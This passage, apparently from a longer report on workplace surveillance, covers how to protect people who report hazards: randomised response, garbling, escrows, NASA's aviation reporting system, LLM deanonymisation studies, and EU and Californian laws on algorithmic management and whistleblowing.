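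The dilemma is worst when threats are rare. Suppose ten people in a million are real threats, and a system correctly classifies 99 per cent of threats and 99 per cent of everyone else. It will flag nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. This is a strong argument against punishing flagged people automatically, but a weaker one against using the system to decide whom to investigate, since it still cuts the list from a million people to about 10,000.

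An overseer looking for common harms would get a larger share of correct alerts. If a system harms 4,000 people out of 100,000, a detector with the same accuracy would find 3,960 of them and wrongly flag 960 others, so about four-fifths of its alerts would be right. But like an audit, the detector would miss any harm that nobody had set it to look for.

China's zero-Covid policy shows how officials can misuse a system when they control both its data and its consequences. A health code on people's phones turned green, yellow or red to show their supposed risk of infection, and a red code could confine them to their homes. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province left depositors unable to withdraw their savings, local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. Each false red also made the code a less accurate measure of infection risk.

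In November 2022, protests against the restrictions spread to many cities. People held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to look for. On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, while the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening followed by abrupt loosening "threshold whiplash".

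The protests are good evidence that surveillance and censorship do not reliably prevent mass dissent, but weaker evidence that the leadership was badly informed. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* says that the movement grew over months, which gave officials time to notice it, and that economic strain was pushing the government to change course. Leaders may have known about the anger and kept the policy anyway.

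Surveillance probably did at least help the authorities find people who had taken part afterwards. It is less useful for correcting a policy or a schedule. If two warehouse workers rush to unload a heavy trailer on time, a camera's recording may look like a success, and the manager would have to ask them what problems the rush had caused.

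## Reporting methods that hide who complained

The two workers who rushed to unload the trailer are more likely to tell the manager about it if their answer cannot affect next month's shifts. Accepting reports without names often does little to hide who made them, though it is the obvious way to protect the workers.

### Why leaving out the name is not enough

Suppose the warehouse removes the name field from its hazard form, and someone writes that two people had to unload a heavy trailer on Tuesday night. The rota shows who those two people were. A more cautious worker could leave out the day. The manager then couldn't tell which of the twelve people who unload trailers wrote the report, but also wouldn't know which trailer to investigate.

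Details that look harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. In a set of mobile-phone records, four places and times singled out 95 per cent of people. Employers often hold similar records. The workers and managers whom Sum and colleagues interviewed had experience of surveillance that included tracking people's location and computer activity. If a log shows that only one person opened the hazard form on Wednesday morning, a manager can work out who made a report then, even if the form didn't ask for a name.

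People can also be identified from what they write. Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real names. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 per cent, and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

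Lermen and colleagues also tried the method on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research correctly and 2 wrongly, and it gave no answer for the other 22. They checked these matches by hand but could not be certain of them.

The success rate for hazard reports could be lower or higher. The Hacker News users had made their names public, so they had probably been less careful than people who want to hide. In a harder test, a related method for linking the same people's accounts across film discussions on Reddit found only 2.8 per cent of the matches when set so that 99 per cent of its answers were right. A hazard report may also be only three sentences long. But an employer has only a dozen people to choose between and already has their emails for comparison. Lermen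 and colleagues did not test this situation, and AI models have improved since the paper came out in February 2026.

Software can also disguise a worker's writing style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that identified who wrote news articles, partly by measuring their style. The agent's reasoning was then used to guide a rewrite that made the writer harder to recognise but kept the meaning. A worker could disguise a complaint in this way, preferably without using a chatbot whose conversations the employer can read. But a change of style will not hide the worker if only two people know about the problem.

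### Randomised response

Another approach is to make each answer ambiguous, so that it reveals little even with a name attached. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Stanley Warner proposed doing this with a spinner that the interviewer cannot see. The spinner points to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p. In the warehouse, A could stand for "I have seen a hazard and not reported it" and B for "I have not". The worker says only whether the spinner points to the statement that is true of them, so workers in either group can answer "yes".

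Let s be the true share of workers in group A. They say yes when the spinner points to A, and everyone else says yes when it points to B. The expected share of yes answers is therefore

y = sp + (1 − s)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + s(2p − 1).

Solving for s gives Warner's estimator:

s = (y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

If p is 0.75 and 35 per cent of workers say yes, the estimated share in group A is (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 20 per cent. Out of 100 workers, the 35 who say yes would include 15 who kept quiet about a hazard and 20 who did not. Someone who says yes therefore has a 43 per cent chance of being in group A.

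This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With n people, its variance is

s(1 − s)/n + p(1 − p)/((2p − 1)²n).

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second comes from the spinner. If s is one half and p is 0.75, a survey using the spinner needs about 400 people to get a standard error of 5 percentage points. A direct survey needs only about 100 if everyone tells the truth. If p is one half, the answers contain no information, so the estimator does not work.

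Direct surveys can lose their advantage over randomised ones when people lie. In one of Warner's comparisons, 60 per cent of a population belong to the sensitive group, and a tenth of that group deny it when asked directly. If 1,000 people take part and the spinner makes everyone honest, the randomised survey's mean squared error is 60 per cent smaller than the direct survey's when p, the chance that the spinner points to the sensitive group, is 0.7, but 62 per cent larger when p is 0.6. Warner did not test whether a spinner would make people honest.

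In a common variant of randomized response, people are told to roll a die in secret, say yes if it shows 1 or 2, and otherwise answer truthfully. But a frightened worker who rolls a 1 can still say no. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which respondents often ignored such instructions and gave the safer answer.

If 10 per cent of workers have a complaint, 40 per cent should say yes under the die's rules. If only the workers with a complaint say yes, the share is 10 per cent and the estimated complaint rate is minus 35 per cent. The die also stops protecting them, because everyone who says yes has a complaint.

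### Garbling

Garbling means adding known random noise to reports, so that no single recorded report proves that a given person complained. In the version Boudreau and colleagues used, the survey system adds the noise, so it doesn't depend on frightened people following instructions. The system records every yes as a yes, and also records a known share g of the no answers as yes. If a share s of workers say yes, the recorded share is

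y = s + (1 − s)g,

which gives

s = (y − g) / (1 − g).

If g is 0.2 and 28 per cent of answers are recorded as yes, the true share of yes answers is 0.08 / 0.8, or 10 per cent. Out of 100 workers, 10 said yes, and the system changed 18 of the other 90 answers to yes. Only 10 of the 28 recorded yes answers, or 36 per cent, are therefore genuine.

| Share of "no" answers changed to "yes" | Recorded "yes" if 10% of workers say yes | Chance that a recorded "yes" is genuine |
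|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 10% | 19% | 53% |
| 20% | 28% | 36% |
| 50% | 55% | 18% |

Garbling makes a complaint less incriminating. It also makes silence less safe, because the system may record a complaint from someone who said no. In the model by Boudreau and colleagues, a worker with a genuine complaint says yes if

B + (1 − g)(V − qH) ≥ 0.

Here B is the relief of speaking up, V is the good the worker expects a recorded complaint to do, q is the chance that the record leaks, and H is the harm from a leak. H grows with the likelihood that the recorded complaint is genuine. Suppose B and V are both 1, q is one half, and H is 10 times that likelihood. Without garbling, the likelihood is 1 and the total is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3, so the worker keeps quiet. With g at 0.2 and the likelihood at 36 per cent, the total is 1 + 0.8 × (1 − 1.8) = 0.36, so the worker speaks up.

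If the system changes each answer independently, the number it changes varies by chance. Boudreau and colleagues instead aimed to force a yes in exactly two out of every ten records. When 10 per cent of people say yes, this removes about nine-tenths of the variance that garbling adds. But it also weakens the protection. A manager who sees three recorded complaints in a team of ten, and knows the system forced two, can be sure that at least one person complained.

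### Responding less sharply to each report

Hiding the record of a complaint doesn't protect the person who made it if the overseer's response reveals the complaint. If an inspector visits the loading dock only after a hazard report, the supervisor can infer from each visit that somebody has reported a hazard. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2018) models this problem with an overseer, a possible wrongdoer and a potential informant. The wrongdoer threatens to retaliate if the overseer intervenes. The more interventions depend on reports, the better the wrongdoer can use the threat to deter reporting. An overseer who responds too sharply to reports may therefore stop receiving them.

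An overseer can protect informants by sometimes acting without a report and sometimes not acting on one. Suppose a company receives a hazard report in 10 per cent of months. It inspects after 80 per cent of the reports, and in 20 per cent of the months without one. On average, it inspects in 26 months out of 100, and 8 of those inspections follow a report, so there is only a 31 per cent chance that any given inspection followed a complaint. The other inspections can serve as random audits.

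Ignoring a fifth of reports is hard to defend when a load could fall on someone. The company could instead inspect after every report and in 40 per cent of the other months. This would hide complainants better, because only 22 per cent of inspections would follow a report. However, the company would have to inspect in 46 months out of 100.

As Boudreau and colleagues summarise it, Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend starting with little enforcement and making the response less revealing until people are willing to complain. The overseer then increases enforcement without making it more revealing. For example, the company could begin by inspecting after 16 per cent of reports and in 4 per cent of other months, and later raise these to 80 and 20 per cent. In both cases a visit is four times as likely after a report, so it reveals no more than before about whether someone complained.

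### A test in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tested garbling on 2,245 workers, about four-fifths of them women, at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers from an independent university institute called the workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

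The researchers randomly assigned workers either to answer direct questions or to have their answers garbled, with g = 0.2. Before hearing the questions, workers in the garbled group learned how the system would change answers. The researchers also varied whether interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and whether they asked workers to name their team and supervisor.

| Type of harassment | Reported under direct questions | Increase with garbling, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Relative increase |
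|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 (1.5 to 7.4) | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 (2.0 to 6.8) | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 (2.5 to 7.0) | 271% |

All three kinds of report rose by a similar number of percentage points, but the relative increases for physical and sexual harassment were much larger because so few workers reported either when asked directly. Reports of threats rose by 12 points among men and 3 among women.

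Building trust and leaving out the team's identity did not reliably increase reporting on their own, but they may have helped when combined with garbling. The manufacturer's own complaint channels would have revealed even less than the direct questions. Based on what workers said about using those channels, the company would have learned of sexual harassment from 1.9 per cent of workers, compared with 7.7 per cent in the garbled surveys.

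Most workers seem to have understood the method, since only 9 per cent got either of two questions about it wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all of those workers as saying no, the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. Garbling made no difference to answers to a later question about supervisors obstructing leave requests, which everyone answered directly. This suggests that workers were responding to the protection on particular questions, and had not simply become more trusting. However, the explanation of garbling included an assurance that it was safe to report, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have contributed to the increases. They suggest a trial with the same wording but only one forced yes in every hundred answers.

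The experiment is good evidence that fear, or something like it, had been suppressing reports, but it cannot show that every additional report was true. Workers with enough schooling to become supervisors might gain from removing one, yet they did not account for the increase. But the company's executives were to see only overall results, so nobody could use an answer to get a particular supervisor punished. The experiment also does not show whether garbling keeps working over years of use. Garbling also depends on staff following the procedure. One interviewer did not, and the researchers discarded all 101 of that person's interviews.

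### Escrows

A reporting escrow holds a complaint until someone else makes a matching one. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed it to reduce the "first-mover disadvantage" of speaking first. A victim of sexual harassment, for example, could leave a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who would forward it only after receiving at least one more allegation against the same person. With an escrow, Kuran's first critic, who cannot know whether a second will follow, doesn't have to risk being the only one to speak.

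Callisto, an American non-profit, runs an escrow for students who have survived sexual assault. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* describes the first version, in which students who were not ready to report could choose to have their reports sent to the college only if another student named the same perpetrator. The current version puts matched survivors in touch with a confidential adviser on their legal options, whether or not they report. According to Callisto's *Our Impact*, it opened to every American college in autumn 2023.

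Callisto says that 15 per cent of the entries in a two-year pilot led to a match. One user wrote on Callisto's website that the idea of reporting had "paralyzed" them, but they would have reported at once if the perpetrator might harm others. They had a match within months. Callisto also says that users of its first version were six times more likely to report an assault, but people who seek out a reporting tool may already be more willing to report.

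An escrow works best when a fault affects many people. Suppose each person harmed has a 30 per cent chance of leaving a complaint, independently of the others, and the escrow needs two complaints before it releases them.

| People harmed by the same fault | Chance that the escrow releases the complaints |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 99% |

An escrow that holds complaints until they match others works well for complaints about software, which can treat hundreds of people in the same way. Workers could name a system instead of a person, though the escrow would have to match "two people on a heavy trailer" with "unsafe crew sizes" as the same fault. Waiting for a match is also dangerous if the first complaint describes a hazard that could injure someone next week.

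Boudreau and colleagues doubt that escrows would help much in the factories they studied. In teams where at least one surveyed worker reported sexual harassment, there was only an 8 per cent chance that a second did. But the survey covered about seven workers per team, and the average team had 53. If 7.7 per cent of a full team had been harassed, there would be about four victims, so the survey may have missed some victims' colleagues who had the same complaint.

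An escrow can hide criticism only for a time, as can Airbnb's simultaneous release of reviews. Once the escrow forwards the complaints, the recipient may learn who made them. The complainants are then no longer alone, but they could all still get lower scores.

### Aviation safety reports

The longest-running example comes from American aviation. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling anyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

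The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and can penalise them, responded by funding a reporting system. It asked the space agency NASA, which has no such powers, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report, with their identifying details on a separate strip.
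2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It passes these reports to the authorities, including the FAA, with the names still on them.
3. For other reports, NASA can use the strip to contact the person with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time and returns it without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes any other information that could identify the reporter or anyone the report names.

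The FAA cannot use these reports to penalise anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation in another way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
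- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The reporter keeps the returned strip as that proof, so NASA has no list of names to leak. The FAA said in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, reported an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA also says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions for pilots during critical parts of a flight.

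These figures show that people use the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented, which NASA says cannot be known. *NASA ASRS Reports*, by the pilots' association AOPA, says that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver. Such reports can still reveal a hazard, but they probably over-represent incidents for which a pilot could be punished.

A warehouse could copy much of this by having an outside body receive hazard reports and return the names to the workers who filed them. The employer would also have to promise not to punish workers for honest mistakes they report, such as unloading a trailer unsafely. The FAA waives only its own penalties, so its waiver does not show how to stop a private employer from retaliating.

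### What the protection costs

Garbling deliberately creates false complaints. In the example with g at 0.2, 18 of the 28 recorded complaints come from people who said nothing was wrong, so it would be unjust to dismiss a supervisor over a single complaint. Boudreau and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as a training seminar for the supervisor or a more thorough yearly review. Mild responses also give people less reason to lie. If recorded complaints affected a supervisor's promotion, a rival could file a false one and deny having done so.

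Looking for teams with many complaints helps only somewhat. If the system changes each "no" to "yes" with an independent probability of one in five, a team of ten with no complaints has a 3 per cent chance of recording five or more. A company with 100 such teams would expect about three of them to reach that number, and might investigate their supervisors without cause.

Other methods can let false accusations through. Two people can agree to accuse the same person through an escrow. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that NASA does not verify the reports it receives. NASA passes information to authorities who can investigate, but once it has returned the strip, nobody can ask the reporter another question. Secrecy may also make laws against retaliation harder to use, because an employer can claim not to have known who complained.

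Garbling and randomised response lose the most detail because they work with fixed questions. They would have revealed the understaffed trailers only if somebody had thought to ask about crew sizes. Aviation reports keep the reporter's account of what happened, so they can reveal faults that nobody expected. An overseer could use these reports to discover a fault, then a garbled survey to estimate how many people it affects. Comparing that estimate with the number of ordinary complaints would give a rough reporting rate.

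### When a scoring model reads the record

When a complaint could have come from any of twelve workers, a manager may hesitate to punish any of them, but a scoring model can take a few points off all twelve.

Garbling can reduce the penalty for complaining in the earlier model that predicted quitting. That model gave the 100 workers who complained a score of 70 and the other 900 a score of 90. If the company garbles the complaint records with g at 0.2, it records 280 workers as complainers, including 180 who never complained. Of these 280, 30 real complainers and 18 others would be expected to quit, or 17 per cent, so the whole group gets a score of 83. The penalty falls from 20 points to 7, but the 180 workers who never complained now receive it too. Because each silent worker has a one-in-five chance of receiving the penalty, complaining lowers a worker's expected score by only about 6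 points.

Repeated surveys can undo this protection. Suppose that 10 per cent of workers have a lasting complaint and report it every month, and that the system adds new noise each time. A single recorded yes comes from a worker with a real complaint 36 per cent of the time, two in a row 74 per cent, and three in a row 93 per cent. The system could prevent this by deciding once for each worker whether to change a no, and reusing that decision every month.

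| Method | Protection against a scoring model | What the model must not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Report without a name | Weak | The text, the time of filing and device logs |
| Randomised response | Partial, if people follow the instructions | Each person's answers |
| Garbling | Partial, and weaker if the noise changes each time | Each person's recorded answers |
| Escrow | Strong until the complaints match, then weak | Unreleased complaints, and names after release |
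| Outside body that returns names | Strong | Logs of who contacted that body |

Payment rules that reward honest answers do not hide who complained, because someone has to record what each person said. Hiding individual identities is also not enough if the model receives the number of complaints from each team. It could then lower the score of everyone on the loading dock, much as Amazon's heatmap rated entire stores.

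The safest arrangement is to keep complaint records out of the score and have an outside body receive the reports. Workers would need to contact it on their own phones, outside working hours. The body should pass on less urgent reports in batches, because otherwise a model with access to the rota could link a report that arrived on Wednesday to the two people who unloaded a trailer on Tuesday night.

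## Laws and union agreements that protect complaints

An outside body can keep a worker's name from the employer, but the employer can still guess who complained and lower that person's score, or lower the scores of everyone who might have complained. A law can forbid this retaliation, but it will make a frightened worker more willing to report a hazard only if it lowers the penalty the worker expects.

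### New rules in the European Union and California

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through apps, who number about 43 million according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The 27 member states had to put the directive into effect through national laws by 2 December 2026. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had done so (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia), while about half of the others were still debating their laws. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, gives a final count of four and reports that unions warn other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*.

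In the remaining 23 countries, couriers generally cannot sue a private platform under the directive itself. They have the directive's rights only if other laws already provide them.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated discipline of workers in October 2025. He considered its rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). On 30 September 2026, he signed a narrower successor, SB 947, and three other bills on technology at work.

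| Law | Starts | Main rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | A person must confirm automated decisions to discipline or dismiss | Human review of shifts and pay; independent contractors |
| AB 1883 | 1 January 2027 | No AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects neural data | Predicting who will complain or join a union |
| SB 951 | 1 January 2027 | Notices of mass layoffs must say which jobs AI is replacing | Complaints of any kind |
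| AB 1331 | 1 January 2027 | No surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Break rooms, where workers compare notes |

Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that employers had until then used monitoring and algorithmic management with "literally no rules of the road".

### Limits on what an employer may infer

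The Platform Work Directive bars platforms from using automated systems to process personal data to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union or taking collective action. Platforms also may not use these systems to infer a worker's union membership, health or political opinions, or to process data on the worker's emotional state or private conversations. Nor may the systems be used to collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. These limits protect self-employed couriers as well as employees.

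A platform that marked couriers down for messaging known complainers would break these rules. The directive offers much less protection against systems like Amazon's heatmap, which ranked Whole Foods stores by their risk of unionising. A grocery chain is not a platform, and totals for a whole store may not count as personal data.

California nearly banned such predictions for all employers. California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in May, describes a ban on using surveillance tools to infer whether workers were engaging in legally protected activity. The bill's author cited the heatmap, as well as a Google system that alerted managers to meetings of 100 or more employees and a survey tool that could produce a "union vulnerability index". Legislators later removed this ban. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), prohibits only two uses of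 AI surveillance tools by employers, which are inferring emotions and collecting neural data (measurements of the nervous system).

The EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical and safety purposes. The Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the ban doesn't seem to cover software that reads staff messages for signs of resentment. California's ban does seem to cover such software, because it applies to tools that collect communications. Neither ban clearly covers a model that predicts who will complain but doesn't label anyone's emotions.

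Such rules probably do little for a worker who is already hesitating to submit a hazard form, because workers can rarely tell what their employer's software infers. The rules may help earlier, when a worker is deciding whether to discuss the trailers with colleagues.

### Keeping complaints out of scores

The AI Act also bans social scoring by companies and governments. The ban covers AI systems that grade people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits, if a low score leads to either of two results:

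- worse treatment in a part of life unrelated to the one the data came from
- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

The ban does not cover lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, such as checking whether a borrower can repay. It has applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act would not change either ban.

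A scheme like the one in Suining, which took points from petitioners, would probably break the rule if AI calculated the points. The warehouse's reliability score is a harder case because attendance and shifts both concern work. A worker would have to argue that losing shifts over a hazard report was unjustified. The Act also doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. A developer who wrote in a two-point deduction for each grievance might therefore escape the ban, even though the ban might apply to a model that learned the same deduction from past records.

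SB 947 is more direct. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from using an automated system to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". Californian workers already have a legal right to report hazards, so an employer who cut someone's shifts because software had deducted points for a report would seem to break this rule. The outcome is less certain if the software predicts who will quit and has learned that complainers quit more often. The employer could reply that it acted on the risk of losing the worker, and that the complaint was only one sign of that risk. No court can have settled the question, because the law does not take effect until July 2027.

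Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has similarly forbidden American lenders to treat applicants worse for exercising in good faith their rights under consumer credit law, including the right to dispute a credit report. Some borrowers still fear that a dispute will lower their score, perhaps because they do not know about the rule or doubt that it covers how scores are calculated.

The Platform Work Directive addresses this doubt by requiring platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated systems and how a worker's behaviour affects decisions. It also requires member states to protect people from any adverse consequences of complaining to a platform. Together, these rules could reassure a courier that a complaint won't lead to fewer orders, if the courier believes what the platform discloses.

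### Human review

SB 947 requires the following steps when an employer relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone:

1. A person checks the result against the data behind it or against other evidence, such as personnel files, interviews or customer reviews.
2. If the person cannot confirm the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
3. The employer tells the worker in writing that it relied mainly on software and that a person confirmed the result, and names someone to contact.
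4. The worker can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

This review should catch some plain errors, like the lateness figure Shipt gave Sandra C., though as a contractor she would have no rights under SB 947. It helps less when a manager resents a worker's hazard report but cites eleven late returns from breaks, because the reviewer can confirm all eleven without asking why anyone looked them up. A change of shifts probably doesn't count as discipline, so the penalty the warehouse worker fears would not trigger a review.

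Legislators narrowed SB 947 before it was signed. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), they removed the deactivation of platform accounts from the bill, replaced "worker" with "employee", and reduced a right to 12 months of data to a right to a description. Most app-based drivers in California gain nothing from the law because they are independent contractors under a 2020 ballot measure. The signed text still mentions "deactivation" once, in the clause on burden of proof.

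The Platform Work Directive covers similar drivers in Europe. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. A worker can ask for a review and should get a reply within two weeks. The directive also forbids platforms from dismissing or disciplining people for overseeing automated systems, including for overriding the systems' decisions, a protection that naviHealth's case managers did not have.

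Having a person sign off on a decision is not enough if that person contributes nothing to it. In a 2023 case about drivers whom Uber had removed for suspected fraud, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that the human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic.

### Retaliation and the burden of proof

SB 947 also bars employers from punishing workers for using their rights under it, complaining to California's Labor Commissioner or helping an investigation. The state can seek damages, court orders and a civil penalty of $500 for each violation. Workers cannot sue under the law because legislators removed that right.

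What such a rule is worth to a frightened worker depends on how likely it is to work. Suppose that p is the chance of punishment, L is the loss it would cause, and c is the chance of getting the money back through the law. The expected loss is

pL(1 − c).

If a worker expects a one-in-two chance of losing $600 in shifts and a one-in-ten chance of recovering the money, the expected loss falls only from $300 to $270. If the chance of recovery rises to one half, the expected loss falls to $150. If the law also makes the employer half as likely to retaliate, it falls to $75. Rules that deter retaliation can therefore help as much as rules that compensate for it, and they spare the worker the wait for compensation.

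The burden of proof has a large effect on c, since the employer usually holds the records. Under SB 947, once the state shows that software contributed to a disciplinary decision, the employer must show that it followed the rules on human review or did not rely mainly on the software. But the burden does not shift under the ban on retaliating against people for exercising their rights, which matters most to someone who has complained.

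An older California law helps fill the gap. Since 2024, courts there have had to presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain complaints, including reports of suspected lawbreaking. The employer can rebut this by giving a legitimate reason. A worker who found out that their monthly score had fallen soon after a report could use this law.

Federal law also forbids employers to punish individual workers for reporting hazards. But a worker has only 30 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and someone whose shifts slowly get worse may not notice the pattern in time. If the department decides not to sue, the worker cannot sue under that law either.

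### Whistleblowers at AI companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some staff of companies that train the largest AI models when they report certain dangers or a breach of SB 53. The danger must be a specific and substantial one to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

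Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and report to their directors every quarter. Besides fear, people stay silent because they believe nobody will act, and the updates address that belief.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors who label data and engineers in other departments. Such an engineer who discovers that a chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses of a medicine would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reasonably believes the employer is breaking a law. That law may not help if the fault is dangerous but legal.

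The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and it forbids retaliation such as changing working hours, reducing pay or giving a negative performance assessment. Deliberately lowering a whistleblower's score could easily count as a negative performance assessment. Once a person shows that they reported a breach and then suffered a detriment, the employer must prove that it acted on other grounds.

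The Commission's AI Office opened its own confidential channel for such reports in November 2025. But a report must concern a breach of the rules, and the person reporting must have learned of the breach through work, which probably excludes most independent testers.

### Complaining together

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It covers two workers who report a problem together, and a single worker who speaks for colleagues or tries to get them to act. A worker who complains only about their own shifts is generally not protected, so workers are better protected if they talk to each other before complaining. The Act excludes independent contractors, supervisors and farm workers. An employer that breaks it may have to reinstate a worker and pay lost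 wages, but does not pay a fine.

In October 2022, Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, proposed extending this protection to automated management. Abruzzo decided which cases to bring, but the board ruled on them. She wanted the board to presume that an employer had broken the law if its surveillance and management practices, taken together, would tend to stop a reasonable employee from acting with colleagues. Under her proposal, even an employer with a good enough business reason would normally have had to disclose what technology it was using and why.

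The board never adopted the proposal, and Abruzzo's acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew it in February 2025. Older rulings against spying on union activity still stand, but they are easier to apply to a manager who watches a union meeting than to software that records everyone all the time.

The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to let workers contact each other and their representatives privately and securely, through the app or some equally effective means, and bars platforms from monitoring these conversations. Couriers who never meet could use such a channel to learn whether others have the same complaint. They may still hesitate to discuss a platform on its own app, and an independent messaging service might reassure them more.

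An organisation such as a union can also complain on behalf of people who are afraid to. Deliveroo's Italian business once gave riders a reliability score that fell if they missed a booked session without cancelling in time, and riders with higher scores chose their sessions first. The score made no allowance for illness or strikes, so it penalised a form of protest whether or not anyone intended it to. Three trade union bodies sued, which meant that no rider had to bring the case alone. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system, which Deliveroo had already stopped using, was discriminatory and awarded the union bodies €50,000.

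### What union contracts add

Union contracts can give workers rights over monitoring that the law does not. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,634 American union members that the polling company YouGov ran in early 2025. Thirty-eight per cent said their contract had at least one term on automated management or monitoring, and another 42 per cent did not know whether it had any. The most common term was a duty to notify workers of new tools, which 23 per cent reported. Twelve per cent reported a right to correct the data.

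Members also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they understood how tracking tools affected their job and that they had meaningful input into how their workplace used technology. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Appendix* compares members who reported a relevant contract term with those who did not.

| Statement | Difference (standard error) | After adjustment for demographics, sector and union |
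|---|---|---|
| Understands how tracking tools affect the job | 0.76 (0.06) | 0.55 (0.07) |
| Has meaningful input into technology | 1.03 (0.07) | 0.75 (0.08) |

More terms went with higher scores. After adjustment, each additional term was associated with 0.15 points more understanding and 0.21 points more input.

The differences are sizeable, but Hertel-Fernandez says they are not causal. A member who reads the contract and goes to meetings will probably know more about both its terms and the employer's software. A strong union might also win good terms and a say over technology without either producing the other. The same people answered the questions about contracts and influence at the same time, and nobody checked their answers against the contracts.

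The comparison group is also a problem, because only about 950 members could say whether their contract had such terms, yet the analyses include between 1,286 and 1,466 people. Many of those counted as having no such terms must therefore have been people who did not know, and they may well also feel less informed about technology. A stronger test would follow workers before and after a new contract and compare them with similar workers whose contract had not changed.

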